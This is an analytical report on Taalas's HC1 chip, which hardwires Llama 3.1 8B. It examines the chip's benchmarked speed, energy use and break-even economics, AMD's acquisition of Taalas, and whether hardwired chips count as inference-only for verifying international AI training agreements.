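| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis, in heise online |
| Cerebras | 1,936 or 1,981 | Artificial Analysis, in heise online; Techzine |
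| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas's own test |

Cerebras, which makes processors the size of an entire silicon wafer, is the closest competitor. Techzine calculates that the Cerebras chip needs 75 times as many transistors as the HC1 to reach an eighth of the speed. The chip draws 15 kilowatts, according to heise online, but its owner can load a different model.

The Nvidia figures probably make the HC1's lead look larger than it is. An H200 that reads 16-bit weights can reach at most 300 tokens a second on this model, so 230 tokens a second looks like a 16-bit result. The HC1 runs a version with 3-bit and 6-bit weights. If the H200 ran a 4-bit version and sped up in proportion, it would reach about 920 tokens a second, and the HC1's lead would fall from 73-fold to about 18-fold, which is still large for a chip made in an older process.

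Outsiders have confirmed the rough speed, but only by using Taalas's demonstration chatbot. heise online got almost 16,000 tokens a second. CNX Software saw between 15,000 and 16,000 on typical questions and nearly 20,000 on "what is 2+2?". When its reviewer asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot returned an outline in 0.064 seconds at a reported 15,651 tokens a second, or about 1,000 tokens in total. These speeds are weaker evidence than an independent laboratory's benchmark of a card would be, because the chatbot reported them.

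All of these were short exchanges, and the HC1 has little room for long ones. At 16 bits per number, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 131 kilobytes of KV cache for every token. If one transistor holds each weight, as Bajic says, the weights take up 8 billion of the chip's 53 billion transistors. If the other 45 billion were all SRAM, at six transistors per bit, they would hold about 0.94 GB, enough for roughly 7,000 tokens. The real limit must be lower, because the chip also needs adders and control circuits, and all the users on a chip share the space. Taalas could raise the limit by storing the cache in fewer bits, but the chip would still fall far short of the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 can handle on a GPU. The server's ordinary memory could hold a longer cache, but the chip would then have to fetch it again for each token, which is the bottleneck that hardwiring was supposed to remove.

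Taalas also claims a tenth of the power. This cannot mean one card against one GPU, since an H200 draws up to 700 watts and the HC1 card draws 200. It makes more sense as a claim about energy for the same output:

HC1: 200 W ÷ 16,960 tokens per second = 0.012 joules per token

H200, one user: 700 W ÷ 230 tokens per second = 3 joules per token

H200, 32 users at the theoretical limit: 700 W ÷ 9,600 tokens per second = 0.073 joules per token

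The HC1 uses about 250 times less energy than a GPU serving one user, and about six times less than a GPU running a modest batch. *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (Scott, 2026) reports that the company hopes for models a thousand times more efficient than their software counterparts. The single-user saving is about a quarter of that, and the saving against a batched GPU is far smaller.

The quality of the answers is harder to judge. In a statement quoted by a CNX Software reader, Taalas concedes that its rounding causes "some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks", but does not say how large they are. It explains that low-precision number formats were not yet standardised when work on the chip began. heise online considers it unclear how much the rounding would hurt on tasks more complex than simple chat. The HC1's achievement is the speed at which it runs Llama 3.1 8B. heise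 online points out that a quantised version of the model also runs, though very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer.

### Larger models are still plans

At the launch, Taalas promised a mid-sized reasoning model on the same HC1 silicon for spring 2026. It also planned to deploy a leading large model on a second-generation chip, the HC2, in winter 2026. The HC2 is supposed to hold about 20 billion weights instead of 8 billion, use standard 4-bit numbers and run faster.

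The Next Platform describes the first step differently, as a version of Llama 3.1 with 20 billion weights on a single chip by the summer. Meta never released Llama 3.1 in that size, and Kharya gave 20 billion as the capacity of the next generation, so the article may have merged two plans. In August, SiliconANGLE still described the HC2 as a chip with a target size, and AMD's announcement of the purchase that month named neither the HC2 nor any other Taalas product.

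Taalas has published figures for one much larger model. At the launch it compared its chips with Nvidia's B200 on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights, as well as on Llama. The Next Platform guesses that the Taalas system would have needed about 35 cards, and simple division suggests which cards these were:

671 billion ÷ 8 billion per HC1 = 84 chips

671 billion ÷ 20 billion per HC2 = 34 chips

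The guess therefore fits the HC2, which did not exist in February. Taalas also said customers would not be able to link cards to run larger models until later in the year. Unlike the Llama results, which come from hardware that people outside Taalas have used, the DeepSeek results must have come from a simulation. They are a forecast of how about 30 chips would perform together, based on assumed speeds for a chip nobody had built and for connections nobody had tested at that scale.

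We can check Kharya's claim that a model with trillions of weights would take a few tens of chips with the same division. One trillion weights would need 50 HC2s, which just about fits the claim, but three trillion would need 150, which is well over a few tens.

### AMD buys the company

On 6 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced a definitive agreement to acquire Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, without giving a price. AMD said it would build Taalas's technology into its accelerator roadmap and develop systems that combine it with Instinct, its line of GPUs. According to *AMD-Aktie* (2026), a German report for investors, AMD announced on 17 November that the purchase was complete.

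AMD left the price of its Taalas acquisition out of its press releases, but its November quarterly report put it at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). Up to about $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet, so only about $1.5 billion is certain.

This is a lot of money for a company that had 25 employees in February and has not announced a product price. It shows that a large chipmaker takes the technology seriously, but not that anyone has made money from hardwired models. AMD has not forecast any revenue from them, according to *AMD-Aktie*. The Russian report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* notes that AMD has also not said which of its accelerators will use the technology or when they will reach the market.

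AMD may have wanted the design process as much as the chip. *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (Futurum, 2026) argues that AMD was also buying a way to turn a model into silicon in two months and a team of founders who know how AMD works. If so, the first AMD product to benefit might be a mostly programmable chip that uses Taalas's dense circuits for some fixed part, rather than an MSIC.

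A true MSIC could also plausibly be paired with a GPU. Techzine describes a growing practice of splitting a request between two kinds of chip, one for prefill and one for decode. In speculative decoding, a small hardwired model could draft several tokens at a time for a larger model on a GPU to check in a single pass. Drafting suits a small, heavily rounded model because the larger model rejects its mistakes. AMD has announced neither arrangement.

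### Google keeps its weights loadable

Techzine sees a general shift towards etching models into silicon. Besides Taalas, its main example is Google's Frozen v2, an internal chip project whose details emerged a few weeks before the AMD deal. This example partly supports the claim, because the chip fixes only parts of Gemini's architecture and, as The Decoder reported, still accepts new weights.

Google designs both the model and the chip, so it knows better than any outside supplier when the next Gemini will arrive and how much of the old architecture it will keep. Google had considered fixing the weights too, but dropped the idea. Its choice suggests that, for a leading model that its developer updates often, fixing the architecture may be worth the loss of flexibility but fixing the weights may not. The evidence is second-hand, and Google has not explained the decision.

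OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing their own processors. Techzine presumes these will also suit the structure of language models, but that would not make them MSICs. The closest Chinese counterpart to Taalas's chip is the HNLPU, which is still only a design.

### The break-even calculation

A hardwired chip costs money before it produces a single token, because the foundry needs new masks for every model. Each token may then cost less than it would on a GPU. The number of tokens that the chips must produce before they have paid for the respin is:

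break-even tokens = fixed cost of the respin ÷ saving per token

Taalas has not published the first number. Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. If a model cost $1 billion to train, its chips would cost $10 million. This ratio cannot hold for small models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B in about 1.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost some $4 million at $3 an hour. A hundredth of that is about $40,000, far too little to pay for advanced masks.

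The mask estimate by Liu and colleagues is a better starting point. It works out at about $2.3 million for the ten masks that change on each HNLPU chip. Taalas changes fewer layers in an older process, so its masks should cost less, but engineers also have to convert the weights, check the layout and test the first chips. The calculation below uses an assumed total of $5 million for the masks and this work.

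Assume that an H200 costs $3 an hour to rent and serves 32 users at the theoretical limit of 9,600 tokens a second. Assume also that an HC1 card costs $2,000, is worthless after a year, and produces 17,000 tokens a second in total, around the clock. The card's price is a guess, but it roughly fits Taalas's claim that its hardware costs 20 times less than GPUs. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds $175 a year, including the card's share of the server's power.

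H200: $3 an hour ÷ 34.6 million tokens an hour = $0.087 per million tokens

HC1: $2,175 a year ÷ 536 billion tokens a year = $0.004 per million tokens

Saving: $0.087 − $0.004 = $0.083 per million tokens

Break-even: $5 million ÷ $0.083 per million = 60 trillion tokens

An operator would need just over 110 cards to produce 60 trillion tokens in a year. Finding people who want that many tokens is harder, because at 500 tokens an answer, the operator would have to serve about 330 million answers a day, all from the same small model.

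| Assumption | Fixed cost | Saving per million tokens | Break-even tokens | Tokens a day, over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $5 million | $0.083 | 60 trillion | 165 billion |
| The respin costs only the masks, at HNLPU prices | $2.3 million | $0.083 | 28 trillion | 76 billion |
| The respin costs as much as the whole HC1 project | $30 million | $0.083 | 360 trillion | 990 billion |
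| The GPU also runs a 4-bit model, four times as fast | $5 million | $0.018 | 280 trillion | 770 billion |

The last row matters most because a customer who accepts the HC1's rounded weights would presumably accept rounded weights on a GPU, which would cut the GPU's cost per token to about $0.022 and remove most of the saving. Real GPUs fall short of the theoretical limit, so the true figure probably lies between the first row and the last. The comparison would favor the HC1 more if it could process several users' tokens at once in different layers, as the HNLPU is meant to do. Taalas's figure of 17,000 is for one user, so the chip's total could be higher.

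The calculation also assumes that the cards are never idle. Demand for most services varies during the day, and an operator has to buy enough cards for the peak. If the cards ran at a tenth of their capacity on average, the cost per million tokens would rise from $0.004 to about $0.04, and the saving would fall by almost half. GPUs are sometimes idle too, but their owner can load another model and sell the spare hours.

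For a very popular model, the respin is a small part of the cost. The Next Platform imagines orders of a few hundred thousand to a few million chips. At $2,000 each, 300,000 cards would cost $600 million, against $5 million for the respin. But each card still has to earn back its price before the model goes out of use. At full load, a card produces tokens that would cost about $127 a day on the H200, so it would pay for itself in 16 days. That would take more than five months at a tenth of full load, or at full load if AMD charged $20,000 a card.

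### What speed is worth

In the break-even formula, a token is worth what it would cost to generate on a GPU, but some customers might pay more for faster tokens. Techzine suggests using very fast models for complex analysis of financial trades, high-speed data extraction and communication between AI systems, but warns that the rest of the computer system will often be too slow to keep up.

Take an AI agent that writes 2,000 tokens in the course of a task and stops five times to call another program, such as a database, for half a second each time. Prefill aside, the times are:

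B200: 2,000 ÷ 353 = 5.7 seconds of writing, plus 2.5 seconds of waiting = 8.2 seconds

HC1: 2,000 ÷ 16,960 = 0.1 seconds of writing, plus 2.5 seconds of waiting = 2.6 seconds

The HC1 generates text 48 times as fast, but the task finishes only about three times as fast. With one call instead of five, the task would finish ten times as fast. Customers are therefore most likely to pay extra for tasks in which the model works alone.

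Programmable chips also compete for these customers. Techzine reports that OpenAI has promised a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs at 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, and that some customers already have access to it. The HC1 is many times faster, but it runs Llama 3.1 8B, a far less capable model. Many buyers would choose the more capable model, since 750 tokens a second is already much faster than anyone can read.

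### Two months against the life of a model

Taalas answers the criticism that its chips are inflexible by pointing to its two-month respin, but published accounts disagree about what the two months cover. The Next Platform reports that customers get from weights to working cards in that time. SiliconANGLE gives two months as the "tape-out time", which normally ends when the designer hands the finished layout to the foundry. Manufacturing would then add to the two months, and a complete wafer in an advanced process usually takes about three months. Working cards in two months are possible if TSMC keeps half-finished wafers in stock and adds only the upper layers. Even then, only the first cards would be ready in that time, and a fleet of 300,000 would take longer. Any approval that a regulator required for a new model would add to the wait.

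The HC1 is weak evidence that Taalas can turn a new model into a chip quickly. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the chip appeared 19 months later. This comparison is partly unfair, because Taalas was also designing the shared base. Willison still suspected a long lead time, because the company was already promising a better number format for the next generation. The reasoning model planned for spring 2026 would have been the first fair test, since it was to use the existing base.

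If a leading model stays competitive for six months and cards are ready two months after its release, the cards have four months to earn back their cost. Spreading the $2,000 over four months instead of a year raises the HC1's cost per million tokens to almost $0.012 and the break-even point from 60 to 66 trillion tokens. But the operator has to sell that many tokens in 122 days, at about 550 billion a day, more than three times the earlier rate.

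Sources disagree about how long models stay useful. Techzine describes model generations as very short-lived and calls the lag a real problem. The Next Platform argues that the time between major releases is growing and that people become attached to the models they know, as complaints showed when OpenAI moved its customers to GPT-5. Attachment gives chatbot users a reason to stay with a model, but it matters less to a company that pays for software development and can measure whether a newer model does it better.

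The best candidates for hardwiring are probably small models rather than the leading ones. A company that uses a small model to sort messages, transcribe calls or flag forbidden content often has a fixed task and a steady volume. Once the model is good enough, a better one brings little benefit, so it could stay in service for years. The HC1's capacity suits such a model, though only a few companies would need 165 billion tokens a day from it.

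A slowdown in AI development would also strengthen the case for hardwiring models. Techzine mentions legislation, and the industry's growing desire to slow the advance of its models, as reasons to keep existing models for longer. If new models came every two years instead of every six months, hardwiring even a leading model would be much easier to justify.

### Large models and mixtures of experts

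For a dense model, the number of tokens needed to break even does not change much with model size. A model ten times as large needs about ten times as many chips, each with its own weights and therefore its own masks, so the respin costs about ten times as much. Each token also costs about ten times as much on a GPU, so the saving per token grows by about the same factor.

Mixtures of experts break this proportion. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. A GPU's arithmetic for one token depends on the 37 billion, while a hardwired system needs silicon and masks for all 671 billion. Suppose that the HC2 holds 20 billion weights, that its masks cost $2.3 million per chip, and that hardwiring keeps its 20-fold cost advantage:

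Masks: 34 chips × $2.3 million = $78 million

Saving: $0.083 × 37 ÷ 8 = $0.38 per million tokens

Break-even: $78 million ÷ $0.38 per million = about 200 trillion tokens

Again counting only the cost of masks, Llama 3.1 8B breaks even at 28 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek R1 needs about seven times as many. It would need about 18 times as many if each chip held only 8 billion weights, as the HC1 does.

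The assumed 20-fold advantage is generous, because about 95 per cent of the hardwired weights are unused for any given token. Taalas plans to recover some of this loss by pipelining, in which each chip handles one stage of the model and passes its results to the next. The first chip can then start on one user's token while the last chip finishes another's. Keeping all 34 chips busy requires at least 34 simultaneous conversations and enough SRAM to hold all their caches. A single HC1 can be fast and fully used while serving one customer at a time, but a large hardwired system, like a GPU, needs many simultaneous users to be fully used.

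Memory also stores weights that the model seldom uses more compactly. A current stack of HBM holds 36 GB, or 72 billion 4-bit weights, the same number as nine HC1s hold together. A designer could hardwire the parts of a model that every token passes through, such as the attention layers, and keep the experts in HBM. This might well be the cheapest way to build a fast chip for a large model. But most of the model's weights would then be rewritable, so the chip would not be an MSIC.

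## Whether a hardwired chip can only do inference

If governments agreed to limit AI development but wanted existing AI services to continue, they would need to know which chips could train new models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a treaty under which countries such as the United States and China promise not to do large training runs. Inspectors would first set aside chips incapable of such a run, then monitor the rest. A chip that could only do inference would be set aside, and its owner could use it freely without showing anyone code or weights.

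Scher and Thiergart want inference chips that nobody can practically use for training, even a state willing to spend heavily on cheating. They rate the idea's feasibility as "medium", meaning that the technology needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. They estimate that the whole task would take one to four years, assuming political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11, but have low confidence in most of their estimates. They are more pessimistic in their appendix, where they estimate that development and testing would take two years or more before mass production. They also warn there that the task "may prove extremely difficult or effectively impossible", partly because researchers could invent training methods that suit the restricted chips.

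Their examples of existing inference chips are Groq's processor, AWS Inferentia and Etched's Sohu, none of which is an MSIC. They also use Inferentia to show what can go wrong, because the engineer Chaim Rand described in 2023 how to train models on it. In a later post, *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, Rand trains a small image classifier on Inferentia2, the chip's second generation. He raises the speed from 252 to 1,093 images a second by changing the number format, the data loading and the compiler settings. The images are random noise, so the test measures speed and not learning, but every step still calculates the corrections in full and updates all the weights. Rand needed only a rented server and Amazon's own software, because Amazon had optimised Inferentia for inference without removing anything that training needs.

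Scher and Thiergart think some other inference chips would be harder to misuse, because they carry out operations in a fixed order and lack some that training requires. A capable state could still run the missing operations on other chips or approximate them. They are more hopeful about domestic regulation, since companies have fewer resources than states and their employees may report violations.

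### The argument for hardwired chips

An MSIC seems to meet the demand much better than Inferentia does. The argument has four steps:

1. Training changes a model's weights.
2. The main weights of an MSIC cannot change.
3. The chip's rewritable memory is too small to hold another capable model.
4. The chip therefore cannot train a model.

The claim that the main weights cannot change is the most secure, because software cannot alter metal connections. A laboratory can cut or join individual wires on a finished chip with an ion beam, but not billions of them.

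A chip with a fixed architecture and loadable weights, such as Google's planned Frozen v2, doesn't have this protection. Even if its circuits could only run a model forwards, its owner could compute better weights on a GPU, load them into the chip and repeat this as often as necessary. The chip would then run every new version of the model during training. It might still be easier to monitor than a GPU, because it accepts only one architecture.

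The doubtful claims about a true MSIC are that its rewritable memory is too small to matter and that nothing on the chip can therefore be trained.

### What fits in the rewritable memory

The HC1 keeps LoRA adapters in SRAM. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each. For each of these matrices, a rank-16 adapter adds two thin ones that together hold 16 × (inputs + outputs) numbers.

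| Tables in each layer | Dimensions | Adapter numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 4,096 by 4,096 | 2 × 131,072 = 262,144 |
| Key and value | 4,096 by 1,024 | 2 × 81,920 = 163,840 |
| Three feed-forward tables | 4,096 by 14,336 | 3 × 294,912 = 884,736 |
| Total | | 1,310,720 |

Over 32 layers, this comes to about 42 million numbers, or 0.5 per cent of the model, which take up 84 MB at 16 bits each. Judging by its transistor count, the HC1 has room for at most about 0.94 GB of SRAM. An adapter of this size would use about a tenth of that and leave the rest for the KV cache.

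Such an adapter cannot turn Llama into an unrelated model. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table can change the output in only 16 independent directions. Replacing the table with an arbitrary one would require a correction of rank 4,096, whose two tables would hold 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the original.

The owner might try to ignore Llama and put a separate model in the SRAM instead. At 4 bits per weight, 0.94 GB would hold 1.9 billion weights, enough for a small but usable language model. The claim that the memory is too small is therefore not quite right, at least at this upper limit. A better reason why the attempt would fail is that the chip has few circuits that could do the arithmetic. Most of its circuits multiply by Llama's weights and nothing else. Only those for attention and for the adapter multiply two numbers that can both change. For a conversation of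 1,000 tokens, their work per token is roughly:

Attention: 32 layers × 4,096 × 1,000 tokens × 2 = 262 million multiplications

Adapter: 42 million multiplications

Total at 17,000 tokens a second: about 5 trillion multiplications a second

This is about 10 trillion operations a second, counting each multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. An H200 can do nearly 1,000 trillion at 16 bits, so even if the owner could redirect all of these circuits to training another model, it would take about 100 HC1 cards to match one H200. A chip built for longer conversations would have more attention circuits and could do somewhat more operations a second. But nothing Taalas has said about the HC1 suggests that software could redirect its circuits at all.

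An owner could also adjust the model through the KV cache. Someone with direct access could replace its contents with invented entries chosen to steer the answers, a technique called prefix tuning. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers in the cache for each token, so 640 invented tokens contain exactly as many numbers as the rank-16 adapter. On the HC1, this would depend on whether the owner can write to the cache directly. On Li's proposed Immutable Tensor Architecture, it would be easy, because the laptop holds the cache and could add any corrections the owner wanted.

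### Training an adapter

Adapter training normally has three stages. In the forward pass, the chip runs a text through the model and keeps the intermediate results. The backward pass starts from the prediction error and works from the last layer to the first, calculating how each layer's output should have differed. Finally, the training program uses these figures to update the adapter.

The backward pass is a problem for an MSIC even when the main weights stay fixed, because the error has to pass through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers. A table of weights that turns 4,096 inputs into 14,336 outputs must also work in the opposite direction, turning 14,336 errors into 4,096. In the HNLPU, the wires lead from the inputs to the adders, and no circuit carries anything back. The HC1 probably has no such circuit either, since inference doesn't need one.

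Storing intermediate results is less of an obstacle, because a training program can keep only the input to each layer and recompute the rest as needed. The main intermediate results for Llama 3.1 8B take about 4 MB per token, or nearly 8 GB for a text of 2,000 tokens, far more than the HC1's SRAM could hold. Keeping only the layer inputs reduces this to about 0.5 GB.

If the model is open, the chip's owner can avoid these difficulties by training the adapter on a GPU and copying it to the chip, which then only runs the result. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, for example, and it fits on a single GPU. If a developer hardwired a model and never released its weights, customers could not train an adapter this way.

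They might still train an adapter with forward passes alone. The program adds a small random change to all the adapter's numbers and measures the model's error on a batch of text. Then it subtracts the same change from the original numbers and measures again:

slope = (error after adding − error after subtracting) ÷ (2 × size of the change)

If the slope is negative, adding the change helped, so the program moves the adapter a little way in that direction; otherwise it moves the adapter the opposite way. Each step tests only one direction among 42 million, so this method takes many more steps than ordinary training. But Sadhika Malladi and colleagues at Princeton University showed in 2023 that it works for language models with tens of billions of weights, with or without adapters, and needs no more memory than inference.

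The HC1's speed would make up for some of the inefficiency. Suppose that each step uses 32 texts of 200 tokens and the chip processes them twice:

2 × 32 × 200 = 12,800 tokens per step

12,800 ÷ 17,000 tokens per second = 0.75 seconds per step

20,000 steps × 0.75 seconds = about 4 hours

The owner would need to load adapters and read the chip's score for each possible token. If the chip returned only text, the program could instead count how many maths problems the model got right. An ordinary computer could calculate the updates, because each one only adds a multiple of the random change to the adapter.

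How much this matters depends on what a small adapter can change. In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported that adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. In their tests with maths problems on Llama 3.1 8B, even a rank of 1 was enough, which by the calculation above is about 2.6 million numbers, or 0.03 per cent of the model. They explain that each attempt provides very little information, often just whether the answer was right, so a tiny adapter can store everything the model learns. Adapters did worse than full training on large collections of example text, which contain more information than the adapters can store.

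An adapter is therefore poorly suited to storing a lot of new knowledge, but it can give a model a new way of reasoning, which is one thing a limit on training might be meant to prevent. It can also weaken a model's refusals. The conclusion that an MSIC cannot train a model is too strong for a chip with adapter memory like the HC1's. It would hold for a chip without that memory if only the chip's own circuits could write to the cache.

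### Outputs as training material

Even if a chip has no adjustable parameters, its owner can use the text it produces to train models on other chips. The owner could use it to generate synthetic data, or for distillation or reinforcement learning, all of which require large amounts of inference.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for another model to learn from. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that the internet still has about 30 times as much unused text as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and infers that developers are short of good text. He suggests having a reasoning model write many proofs and computer programs, testing them automatically and training the next model on the best. The 110 or so hardwired HC1 cards in the earlier break-even example could write about 15 trillion tokens in three months, as many as were in Llama 3.1's training set. Few developers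 would want text from an 8-billion-weight model, but text from a hardwired version of a good reasoning model would be more useful.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's answers, or the scores the teacher gives to each possible token, so the teacher only has to do inference. DeepSeek used answers in January 2025, when it trained several small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. If Taalas built the R1 system it has simulated, that system could also write training examples for other models.

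Reinforcement learning depends even more on inference. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each step into three phases. First, the current model writes answers, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts. A model with 32 billion weights typically writes about 8,000 per step. A grading program or a second model then scores the rollouts. Finally, the training program runs a backward pass and updates the weights, and the updated model writes the next batch of rollouts.

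Writing the answers takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that it took 58 to 71 per cent of each training step for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65 to 72 per cent for two other training runs. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and, for long answers, over 90 per cent.

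*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a project that taught two existing models to reason in Cantonese. Reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, not counting failed attempts, and all the other training took 327. In the main stage of reinforcement learning, one model spent 81 per cent of the time writing answers and the other spent 87 per cent. Inference therefore accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the project's GPU time, excluding the time other developers had spent training the original models.

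These figures are shares of time, and generation's share of the arithmetic is much lower. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses the standard estimate that a model needs about two operations per weight to generate a token and about six to train on it, because training includes a backward pass. If the program trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for two operations out of eight, or 25 per cent. According to *SortedRL* (2026), generation takes a larger share of the time mainly because memory bandwidth is limited. MSICs avoid this bottleneck for the weights, so they would be fastest at generation, which is the part of reinforcement learning that takes GPUs longest.

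How much this matters for a leading model depends on how much of its training is reinforcement learning. Ord cites a report that xAI trained Grok 4 using roughly as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the initial training on general text. If 70 per cent of the reinforcement learning was generation, inference used about a third of the total computing power for training.

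### Rollouts from a model that cannot change

An MSIC could not simply take over this third. According to the survey on rollout efficiency, the model changes with every update, so the training program needs new answers each time. After the first update, a hardwired chip would be generating answers with an outdated model. These answers would still be of some use for training, but less and less as the model being trained diverges from the one on the chip.

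Training only an adapter removes this limit, because the hardwired weights never go out of date. The chip generates a batch of answers, a GPU with a copy of the model calculates the update, and the developer loads the new 84 MB adapter into the chip's SRAM. The GPU's copy should use the same rounded weights as the chip, or the program will have to correct for the difference. The HC1 could generate all the answers this way for the kind of reinforcement learning that Schulman and colleagues tested.

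A hardwired chip could also draft tokens for a model that is being trained, using speculative decoding. An outdated drafter would slow the process but wouldn't affect what the model learns. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* describes two runs in which drafting cut the generation time per step from 100 to 57 seconds and from 134 to 87 seconds, with no visible difference in accuracy. The drafters in those runs were not hardwired, and one that could never be updated would probably save less time as training went on. If generation takes 70 per cent of a step, even removing it entirely would make the step only 3.3 times as fast.

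Some parts of a training run may not need a model with the latest weights. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* describes training a small model to suggest ideas that help a second model solve problems. A typical step takes 413 seconds. The second model takes about 300 seconds to try out the suggestions, and judging its answers takes another 85. The small model takes 18 seconds to write the suggestions, and updating it takes about 10. If the second model and the judge stay the same throughout, as this division of work suggests, hardwired chips could do the work that takes up more than 90 per cent of the run's time.

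A chip with loadable weights could do the same for any reinforcement learning on its architecture. *SortedRL* reports that one round of answers from a leading 32-billion-weight reasoning model takes 15 to 20 minutes. At 16 bits each, the updated weights take up 64 GB, which a 50 GB-per-second connection would load in under two seconds. A chip like Frozen v2 could therefore write every batch of answers with the current model, while far fewer GPUs did the updates.

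Limits on the connections between chips would not stop this kind of cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists such limits as a way to tell permitted inference from prohibited training, and Scher and Thiergart consider them promising. They work against ordinary large-scale training because groups of chips must exchange corrections for all the weights, about 64 GB for a model of 32 billion weights at 16 bits. Rollouts are only text, so 8,000 answers of 3,700 tokens each, the average length in the larger CantoneseLLM run, take up about 120 MB at 4 bytes a token, less than 1/500 as much. Any connection that can deliver answers to users can also deliver them to a training program. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI treaties, argues more generally that knowing how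 a country divides its computing power between training and inference would not be enough to rule out covert development.

### What a frozen model can teach

Defenders of the "inference-only" label could reply that a frozen model's outputs may help to train other models, but only up to the frozen model's own level. If the chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a leading developer would gain little from training on its outputs.

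For plain copying this is largely right. A student that imitates every answer also learns the mistakes. But the reply is weaker where a program can check the answers. Suppose that a model solves a difficult maths problem once in 20 attempts. The chance of at least one correct solution in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 per cent

The developer discards the teacher's wrong answers and trains a student on the right ones, and the student may then solve similar problems at the first attempt. The student can therefore become better than the teacher usually is, though it still learns from solutions the teacher found. At 1,000 tokens an attempt, an HC1 would need six seconds for 100 attempts. A problem that the model solves once in a million attempts would take one card 16 hours on average.

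The best-known example of a model that rose far above its starting level is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which Ord discusses. The model began with random weights. A search program used it to look many moves ahead, which produced better play than the model's first guesses. DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves the search chose, then repeated the search with the improved model. After 29 million games, the program was rated 5,185, while the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the final model reached 3,055.

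A hardwired chip could run the model for only the first round of such a process. Search could improve on the original model's answers, and GPUs could train a better model on the results, but that model would need other hardware for the next round. Taalas could in principle hardwire it too, but each round would then take at least two months. AlphaGo Zero's entire training took 40 days and, by Ord's estimate, about 1,160 rounds. Loading a new adapter after each round would be much faster, but the improvements would be limited to what an adapter can hold. It is also unclear how much this method could improve language models. Ord wrote in October 2025 that laboratories had not been seen to use it successfully with them, and that it might stall early or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

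The reply is strongest in fields where no program can check the work. A developer can ask a model to write many essays and choose the best, as Ord suggests, but if the same model judges them, it may miss the errors it tends to make. The reply is also less reassuring when the hardwired model is more capable. If a chip contained one of the most capable models of its time, its outputs could be valuable for training other models for years, especially to a developer that had fallen behind.

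### The sense in which the label is true

An MSIC is inference-only in the sense that software cannot change its main weights and it has far too little general arithmetic capacity to train another model at a useful speed. If its owner cannot load adapters or write to its cache, the chip cannot train any part of its own model either. This is close to what Scher and Thiergart ask for, because their main concern is large pre-training runs, which consist mostly of forward and backward passes over fixed text. Hardwired chips could write some of that text but could not run the training passes. A treaty that limited only pre-training could reasonably exclude them from its count of training chips. If the treaty also limited reinforcement learning, inspectors would have to know which model each chip contained, whether it accepted adapters and where its outputs went.

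## How an inspector could check what a chip contains

A treaty that exempted hardwired chips from its limits on training would need a way to confirm that the chips really are hardwired, and with which model. Between rival states a manufacturer's word is not enough, so an inspector would have to check four claims:

1. *The declared model.* Each chip contains the model that its owner has declared.
2. *Nothing else.* The chip cannot run any other model.
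3. *Number and place.* A known number of these chips exist, in known places.
4. *Use.* The owner uses them only as declared.

A chip can pass one check and fail another. It might contain Llama 3.1 8B, as declared, but also an undeclared second model. Or its contents might match the declaration exactly, and the owner might still use it to write fraudulent emails after declaring it for customer service.

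The owner of a GPU can replace the model as soon as the inspector leaves. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where the enrichment of uranium shows whether it is meant for weapons or power stations. Computations leave no physical traces, so a check on a GPU has to cover the software while it runs, for as long as the GPU is in service.

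The wiring of an MSIC physically encodes the model. When the foundry prints that wiring, it fixes which model the chip contains and most of what else the chip could run. An inspector can check both at the factory, or open the chip years later and get the same result. The exception is any adapter memory, which the owner can rewrite at any time.

Fixing the model in a chip's metal does not help an inspector check the claim about how the chip was used, because the metal looks the same after a year of honest work as after a year of fraud. It also does little to help the inspector check the number of chips, since chips are equally hard to count whatever they contain.

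### Comparing the masks with a commitment

The cheapest place to check for the declared model is the foundry, before it makes any chips. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, a short code that a hash function computes from the weight file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the weights or find another file with the same code. The inspector then has three jobs:

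1. Recompute the code from the weight file, to confirm that this is the declared model.
2. Work out which connections these weights require, and compare them with the mask data that the foundry has received.
3. Confirm that the foundry makes its masks from this data and prints the chips with them.

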